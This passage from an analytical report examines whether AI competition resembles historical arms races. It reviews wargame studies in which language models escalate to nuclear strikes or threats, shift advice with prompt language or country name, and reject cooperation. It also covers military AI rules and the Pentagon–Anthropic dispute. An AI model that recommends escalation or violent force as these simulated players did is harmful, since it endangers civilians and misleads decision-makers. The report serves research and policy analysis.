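Newer work on a different question, whether military spending leads to conflict, points the other way. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) combined 75 years of data on 161 countries and found no sign that spending causes conflict in the short run. They reason that their estimates should exaggerate any such effect, because states that foresee a conflict spend more beforehand. Ten years after a 12% rise in spending, conflict is about 2% less likely than average, though it is slightly more likely among autocracies. The wars that do happen after spending rises kill more people.

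The argument from the direction of the bias is good, but most of the conflicts are civil wars, and a rise in one country's spending is not an arms race. When Benmelech and Monteiro look at pairs of countries, they find that higher joint spending reduces conflict only if they include indirect conflict, such as support for the other side's enemies. They find no significant effect on direct fighting between the two countries.

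### Battleships and nuclear missiles

The best-known arms race that ended in war was between the British and German navies. With its navy laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany set out to build a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, strong enough to make the British treat Germany as an equal. In 1908 Germany began building four large warships a year, and a panic in Britain in 1909 led to a huge building programme there. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, compared with Germany's 26.

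In *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), the historian Dirk Bönker argues that the race was over almost as soon as it began and did not cause the decision for war in 1914. But it left both countries distrustful. Losing it also added to a panic among German elites about their country's place in the world, and Bönker thinks Germany would not have gambled as it did in July 1914 without that panic. This makes the race an indirect cause of the kind Crescenzi and Diehl had in mind. It is also a reason for caution about claim 1, because the dangerous party may be the state that has just concluded it cannot win.

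The United States and the Soviet Union raced for four decades, built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and never fought each other directly. Most people attribute this to each side's ability to destroy the other even after being attacked. The two also had more to negotiate about, because by the 1970s neither could expect to gain a lead worth having. The earlier Anglo-German naval talks had failed because Britain wanted to preserve its lead cheaply and Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, blocked any compromise.

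*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002) extended the analysis to all militarised disputes, including those of smaller states. It found no tendency for buildups to lead to escalation among major states after the Second World War, so the Cold War was not an exception to a continuing pattern. Buildups had raised the risk of escalation in disputes between two major states or two minor ones, but not in disputes between a major state and a minor one.

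A confrontation between the United States and China would therefore be between major powers, and arms races between major powers have not been linked to war since 1945. One between the United States and North Korea or Iran would be mixed, with a major power facing a minor one. This is somewhat reassuring, but major powers have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that the data could hardly show a pattern if there were one.

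A state facing a real threat may also be right to arm. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that if a state's situation requires a buildup, arming is its best policy even if war follows. Arms races make war unnecessarily likely when arming is a poor fit for the state's situation. The German fleet seems to be an example, since it made Britain an enemy but was never able to defeat Britain. Whether military AI is another depends on how much security it provides, which is very hard to judge while the technology is changing this fast.

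### Whether AI competition counts

The statistics on past arms races apply to AI only if the present competition resembles the races in the datasets. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies Wallace's definition of an arms race and concludes that it does not. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4–5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. He also objects to the word "arms", arguing that AI is more like electricity than a missile.

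Scharre's spending figure shows that AI was not straining the defence budget, but it does not rule out an arms race, because two states could race hard in something cheap. Wallace's test measures how fast total military spending grows, whereas 0.7% is AI's share of the budget. Raising a $700 billion budget by 10% would have taken another $70 billion, fourteen times what the Pentagon spent on AI research, so AI could not have triggered the test even if its budget had doubled every year for three years. Huntington distinguished races in the quantity of weapons from races in their quality, and software falls under quality.

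More recent figures do not change the share much. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles, out of a national defence request of about $1.01 trillion. Growth from $5 billion in 2020 to that amount would be around 18% a year, well inside Wallace's range for a race. The comparison is rough, because the 2020 figure covers AI research while the 2026 figure includes buying vehicles.

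The total American request was 13% higher than the year before, which also exceeds Wallace's threshold before adjusting for inflation, but spending on autonomy could account for only about a ninth of the rise. China announced a 7.2% increase in its defence budget for 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. It publishes no figure for military AI, so American planners, like everyone else outside the Chinese government, have to guess whether China is matching American spending on it.

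Most of the AI spending that makes headlines is commercial. The $53 billion plan that Alibaba's head announced is about four times the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomy, but it is one company's investment over several years. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, points out that profit drives this spending and that the leading companies are not building weapons. If it were added to military budgets, almost any rich country would look like a participant in an arms race. But ignoring it would also be misleading, since an army can adapt a model that a company paid to develop.

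It is also unclear whether the United States and China are pursuing the same goal. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, asked what anyone was racing toward, given that machine learning does everything from recognising objects to composing symphonies. That question has held up better than their forecast that AI would bring only incremental military improvements for the foreseeable future. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limits on China's industry and the government's own priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other ways. This fits Rendall and colleagues' doubt that China is pursuing superintelligence at all. If they are right, an American lead in the most capable models may worry Beijing less than Washington assumes, and Chinese progress elsewhere may not be a response to the United States.

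Wallace counted a rivalry as an arms race only if the two sides had roughly comparable capabilities, and Russia, North Korea and Iran do not come close to the United States in spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated military spending in 2024 at $997 billion for the United States, $314 billion for China, $149 billion for Russia and $7.9 billion for Iran. North Korea publishes no reliable figures. Russia's spending rose by more than a third that year, far above any threshold for an arms race, but it was paying for the war in Ukraine. All three countries can still do damage with cheap drones or borrowed software and may be dangerous to their neighbours, but it would be a stretch to say that the United States arms in response to Iranian AI.

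### What the word does

Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, and in the interview with Rodriguez he speaks of an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed forces that learn to use AI best. This is probably the better description, but it does not make the situation safe. He worries that each side will automate more decisions to keep up with the other's speed, until neither can control a battle, and that believing they are in a race will lead armed forces to skimp on testing. Poison gas is a precedent for this kind of pressure. Germany developed it in the First World War partly out of fear of French work on it, and soldiers on both sides suffered for little military gain.

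His example of skimped testing supports claim 3 less. Under schedule pressure, the team developing the American V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so militaries can skimp on testing without an arms race too.

A statement by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, comes closer to supporting claim 3. When he ordered the use of AI in a range of military systems, he said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Lawfare, which quotes him, notes that people in Congress and the private sector also cite a race with China as a reason to regulate AI companies lightly. Hegseth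 might have wanted to move fast anyway, but he gave competition as his reason for accepting a safety risk, whether or not political scientists would call that competition an arms race.

Bracken (2026) takes the more alarmed view in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, and his argument does not depend on budgets. He says that AI, combined with drones, satellites and hacked phones, is making it possible to find and destroy targets that survive by moving or hiding, including the submarines and many of the missiles that let a nuclear state strike back after an attack. If he is right, AI threatens the ability to retaliate, which most likely kept the Cold War race from ending in war as the naval race did. The calm that Sample found among major powers after 1945 would then be a poor guide to the next few decades. The main reason to doubt Bracken's view is Fearon's argument that countermeasures can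 protect nuclear arsenals.

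## Wargames and experiments on escalation

No war in the historical datasets involved a language model, so researchers have had to stage crises. They can run the same crisis many times and change one thing, which is impossible with historical cases. Such experiments can test two ways AI could make a crisis more dangerous. A system may recommend more force than a human adviser would, or people may trust its advice when it is wrong.

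### The first games between models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, as the governments of invented nations. The models could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but all five escalated early, sometimes suddenly. Most of the models occasionally did something extremely violent. Some also built up arms against each other, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

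That sequence resembles the arms-race argument on a small scale. But no human group played the same game, so the results can't show whether the models were more warlike than people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes from the experiment that if armed forces deployed such models today, nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement, because nobody can verify how a model will behave in a crisis. This goes too far, since an agreement could restrict where armed forces use models even if nobody can predict what the models would do.

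*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national-security experts. Both groups played two moves of a crisis between the United States and China, choosing from 21 actions, none of them nuclear. The models matched the experts on about half of the actions. On the rest, the models differed systematically and were sometimes more aggressive, and the differences depended on the model.

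The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among team members or only to name the team's actions. In the discussions, the simulated players barely responded to one another, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background. This is a serious gap because a real crisis team includes people whose role is to disagree.

### Payne's nuclear crises

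*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a much longer game. Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had the better nuclear arsenal and Beta the larger army.

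On each turn, a player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Players chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to nuclear attacks on cities. Each option had a numerical value that the players could not see, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

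Whichever side took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Otherwise the game ended at a deadline, if the scenario had one, or after 40 turns. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the ladder, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was an accident.

At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95% of the games. The table shows each model's wins against the other two and the share of its 14 appearances in which it reached each level. A model's game against itself counts as two appearances.

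| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | 450 or higher | Threat to destroy cities, or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, which is probably too high. Two of the options above 450 are threats to attack cities, so a player could pass 450 without using a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three times when a player made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and no strike followed in any of them, the share with nuclear use would be 17 of 21, or 81%. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same 95% as the share of crises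 with nuclear threats. Even 81% would be very high, given that no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Accidents caused some of the worst outcomes. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower option and an accident escalated it. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. A forum post mocked the headlines about the study with the parody *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, which is fair because Payne set the accident rate himself.

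The models behaved very differently. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but at higher levels it mostly went further. It often threatened cities but never attacked them. Gemini was erratic. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, reaching 450 in only 17% of its appearances and losing to both rivals. With a deadline, it reached 450 every time. Payne thinks its safety training made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. The evidence is suggestive, but the scenarios with deadlines also included the most frightening ones, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change.

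Threats usually failed, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. Payne calls it "somewhat alarming" that no player ever chose any of the eight options involving a concession.

The scoring could explain much of this. A player that backed down while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, and victory did not require keeping people alive. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. A real government would welcome that outcome in a nuclear crisis, but in the game it was a stalemate.

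The instructions also encouraged escalation. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, players read that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In the scenarios about a rising and a declining power, players in every game reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, which is the logic of preventive war. But Claude was partly repeating its instructions, since by its own account it had been told that the opportunity might not come again.

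### Later tests under different rules

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same behaviour but did not see it at first. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The crisis ended without war, and did so again after the researchers gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

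League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may drive escalation more than the models' dispositions do. They ran each version only a few times, and because they changed both the objectives and the format from Payne's study, they can't tell which change mattered. If they are right about objectives, the belief that "we must win" becomes more dangerous, because a government that holds it would presumably give its AI advisers the same objective.

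Models rarely recommended nuclear strikes in a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It asked eight American and Chinese models to advise a state in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

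The advice also varied between runs, which an officer who asked only once would not see. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got almost the opposite result by making a nuclear launch the winning move. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected them to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model was run 30 times in each combination of three situations and four languages. Four of the models launched in at least 83% of runs in every combination.

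GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the larger experiments. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of Jensen and colleagues' escalation answers, reached Payne's 450 level in every game with a deadline, and launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs under every condition. Some of the gap between the first two figures arises because a game offers many chances to escalate. A player with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in 20 turns about a third of the time. Most of the gap must come from the rules and instructions, so a single rate of nuclear use for AI in general means very little.

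### Small changes to the question

The language used in a prompt or in a model's reasoning can greatly change its advice, though it should not. In one of Touchent's situations, the nuclear-armed state was already certain to win without launching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs in English, but never in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the launch rate to 93%. With an English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Touchent did not test Chinese, Russian, Korean or Persian, which officials in four of the five states would be likely to use.

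The country's name also affected the models' advice in Jensen and colleagues' test. In otherwise identical situations, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in an average of 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines, which some models cited, rather than bias. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But an American analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's next move might get a more alarming forecast because of the name alone, and such forecasts worsen the security dilemma.

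In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) informally tested newer models by asking whether a state should save 1,000 of its own civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but never when the roles were reversed. Claude Opus 5.5 did not share this sensitivity to nationality and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed it more weakly, so the advice an armed force received could depend on which model it used.

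Wording can also make models more restrained. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a wargame about a crisis over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them to think about coercion, while language about law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. The Chinese models behaved differently from the Western ones. Jensen and colleagues found no such divide, since the most escalatory model in their test, GLM, and the least escalatory, ERNIE, were both Chinese.

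### Whether models would accept limits

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation more broadly by giving 15 models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built on standard games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In 39% of cases, the models failed to choose the action that was best for everyone. Changes to the games improved results by up to 31%.

The 39% figure covers medical malpractice and election manipulation as well as military escalation, so it is not a rate of military escalation alone. What counts as a failure also depends on the game. Suppose two states must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. In a prisoner's dilemma, a model that advises its own state to build them is following that state's interests, even if the result is bad for both states. In a stag hunt, where each state does best by keeping the limit as long as the other does, the same advice would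 show a lack of trust. The prisoner's dilemma calls for different incentives, while the stag hunt might need only good inspections.

The models in Jensen and colleagues' test also had to say whether a state should cooperate with arms control agreements. GLM and Gemini said no about 70% of the time, but the only choices were to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of the prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which are largely what real arms control negotiations are about. The two-choice format may therefore overstate how often the models would reject shared limits.

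### From models to governments

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data on language models but very little on how people would handle a nuclear crisis. They are not surprised that models escalate, given the public writing that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express many of their doubts in private, where models cannot learn from them.

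Their criticism is right about human decisions, but it matters less if the question is what an AI adviser would recommend. To answer that, an armed force needs to test the model in the system its officers will use, with the same instructions and documents. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would use open-ended wargames as stress tests of this kind, but opposes basing plans or policy on them without an auditable case that they are safe.

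Neither models nor human players face real consequences for their decisions in a wargame. League and Dawson note that wargames give human players an unrealistic bias towards action. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with human participants and found that both generally chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Escalation by a model therefore cannot show that AI makes a crisis worse without a human comparison group facing the same crisis, which Payne's experiment did not have.

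Most of these games begin after a crisis has started, much as Wallace looked for arms races only before serious disputes, so they can't show whether AI would make crises more or less common. They also have a model make the leader's decisions or give a single recommendation, whereas seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use. An experiment closer to that arrangement would give one group of officials an AI adviser and another group a human one, then compare their decisions.

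### Experiments with people

In *Intelligence Rising*, people play the states and companies racing to build advanced AI. It is one of the few games about the race itself rather than a crisis that might follow it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play, through structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. Such interviews can reveal strategies a modeller would not have thought of, but they can't measure how often races end in conflict, and the facilitators' own views of AI may have influenced what they noticed and remembered.

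Researchers distinguish automation bias, which is following a machine when it is wrong, from algorithm aversion, which is ignoring it when it is right. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries with an identification task set in a national-security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. The bias towards trusting it too much was strongest among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most, so a short introductory course could make an officer more likely to trust AI too much.

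*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with people at the United States Military Academy and found that the military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. This is some of the best evidence against the fear that soldiers will simply obey AI. But it comes from one country's academy, and an experiment cannot reproduce the exhaustion and fear of a real war. Careful operators would also offer little protection if their commanders adopted a flawed system and left them no time to question it.

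## Written rules for military AI in the five states

Officers can question a machine's advice only if the rules, which governments write before a crisis, give them the time and authority to do so. These rules also offer a direct test of claim 3, that competition makes states give up restraint. If the claim is right, states should loosen their limits because of growing rivalry. Testing this requires an old rule, a newer one and an explanation for the change, and of the five states, only the United States publishes enough to provide all three.

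### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's 2023 summary, the weapon must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war. Any part of the department that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must submit it for review by senior officials, unless an exemption applies.

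The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. That phrase never appears in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision. A commander who sends a drone to pick its own targets within a set area may therefore have exercised enough judgment to satisfy the rule.

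DefenseScoop (2023) listed several types of weapons that are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that protect bases from attacks too fast or too large for people to handle, and systems that use non-lethal force against equipment. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that senior officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". That need will be most common in wartime, when officials will also be most tempted to use untested weapons. The clinic objected that neither version explains what level of judgment is "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities.

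The history of the directive counts against claim 3. The sentence about human judgment in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) barely changed in the 2023 revision, although by then the Pentagon had spent years seeking an AI advantage over China and Russia. The revision also added a condition that weapons using AI must follow the department's ethical principles for the technology. But an armed force gives up little by keeping a sentence this vague, so its survival is only weak evidence of restraint.

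### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The AI strategy that Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 states that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It describes military AI as a race throughout and at one point as an "AI arms race". It sets up seven projects, one of which is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). It also requires the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

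Several of the strategy's orders affect safeguards directly. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board, meeting monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the directive is department policy rather than a statute, so the board's power looks broad enough to cover its reviews and tests. Having that power does not mean the board has waived any review, and the law of war would still apply if it did.

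These orders are the strongest support in the American documents for claim 3, because they use Hegseth's argument about competition to justify a power to set safeguards aside.

The strategy also orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, so that a supplier can't forbid anything the law allows. He explained this change differently, with reasons from American domestic politics. The paragraph containing the order does not mention a rival. It begins by saying that diversity programmes and "social ideology" have no place in the department, and goes on to reject models with ideological "tuning". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued procurement guidance in October 2026 to support Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

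### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The "any lawful use" clause soon led to a dispute with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

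In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

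The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their commanders, not a company, should decide how to fight within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had told him that the department would have to call it in real time to get an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software, although Amodei had told the department that he did not object to that use.

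Joel Thayer defended the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He wrote that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. His concern is reasonable, since nobody planning an attack would want it to depend on a company's permission. But that is a reason to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had already offered to help with.

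On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Two days later the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contracts.

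Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The first law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public. One piece of evidence was an email Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin's order permanently blocks the wider measures but leaves the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

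The second law, passed in 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review its use. That court upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one on 25 September. It reasoned that the law covers the risk that anyone may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It added that Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. The majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It disagreed with Lin on free speech, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because of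 the company's opinions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

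The military went ahead with removing Claude while the courts considered the case. In the summer the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). Lin had already suspended the measures challenged in her court, so the laboratory was presumably relying on the 2018 law. TechNews described the laboratory's deadline as earlier than the Pentagon's. Since 1 September was exactly 180 days after the March memorandum, the department had apparently given itself more time. By September officials expected to move all classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

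On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the start of December 2026, then, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands under the 2018 law, and Lin's ruling against the wider measures remains in effect.

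The dispute is only indirect evidence for claim 3, because neither Trump's announcement nor Hegseth's mentioned China or any other rival state. Their stated reason was that a company must not control military decisions, but Lin concluded that the real reason was to punish a critic. The only link to competition between states is the strategy that introduced the contract clause.

Competition between companies had a more obvious effect. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. That deal reportedly included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed to his staff as "safety theater". This resembles the race to the bottom that Alexandra Samuel described, since a supplier can't easily hold a customer to a limit that competitors don't insist on.

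### China: ethics for civilians, loyalty for soldiers

China has published much about AI ethics but no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, issued in 2021 by an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology, set out six principles, including fairness, privacy and accountability. The most relevant to weapons is controllability, under which people should have full power to make decisions, to refuse what an AI system offers and to suspend it at any time. Read literally, this is stricter than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the norms are general guidance for those who manage, develop, supply and use AI, and they set no procedure for approving a weapon.

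Other official Chinese documents encourage military use of AI. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan called for AI to support command decisions, military simulations and defence equipment. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is central, as on the horizon. These documents show what the government wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to acquire, but not which uses of AI it forbids.

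Chinese military writers disagree about how much to delegate to AI. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania described PLA thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for humans to follow, which would push people out of many decisions. Articles in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, have argued that AI should assist commanders and not replace them. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University found that Chinese defence experts worried about whether they could trust such systems at all. These writers do not set policy, and American military journals contain a similar range of views.

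The Communist Party's control of the army may be a better guide. The PLA serves the Party, not the state. Party committees take the major decisions in most units, and political commissars share authority with commanders. Commissars can watch officers for signs of disloyalty, but they can't do the same with a language model. Leaders this reluctant to let a colonel act alone have good reason to distrust software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

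The same distrust could also lead the Party to favour machines. Software can't be bribed or recruited into a plot against the leadership, and Xi has removed many senior generals since 2023. Official Chinese commentators have long complained of officers who can't judge a situation or make operational decisions. An AI system that advised weak officers and reported everything to Beijing would strengthen central control. The most likely result is probably heavy use of AI for planning and monitoring, with top leaders keeping decisions about nuclear weapons or starting a war. The Party has less reason to object to AI making decisions at lower levels, where a drone must react in seconds.

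If this is right, the most important limit on Chinese military AI is the Party's fear of losing control, rather than ethics or foreign pressure. Competition might weaken this limit, but outsiders would struggle to tell, because China doesn't publish successive versions of its rules for them to compare.

### Russia, North Korea and Iran

Russia's published documents mostly cover civilian AI. A 2019 presidential decree set out a national AI strategy, and the code of ethics that large Russian companies signed in 2021 applies only to non-military systems. Russian diplomats have told other governments about a 2022 Defence Ministry concept on weapons that use AI, but their description is much less useful than a text that others can check. This fits Russia's position at the Security Council that each state should set its own controls.

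North Korea has published no rules on military AI. Its most relevant law, from September 2022, deals with nuclear weapons. It requires the country's nuclear forces to strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers their command. Officers could carry out such a strike from a plan prepared in advance, so the law does not necessarily mean that a computer would launch the missiles. But it shows that the government is willing to give up a last human decision to deter an attack on its leader. State media reported in 2025 that Kim Jong Un wanted drones and AI to have top priority in modernising the armed forces.

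Iran adopted a national AI plan in 2024, and its officials have advertised the use of AI in missiles. Iran has not published a rule on how much of an attack a machine may decide.

A government's silence about its rules for military AI is weak evidence that it has none, and the more secretive the government, the weaker the evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a state has a strict internal limit, and that half of the governments with such a limit would publish it. If the state has published nothing, the chance falls to 33%. If only one government in twenty would publish its limit, as may be true of governments like North Korea's, the chance falls only to 49%. Silence also cannot show that competition loosened a state's limits, since nobody outside the government knows what they were before.

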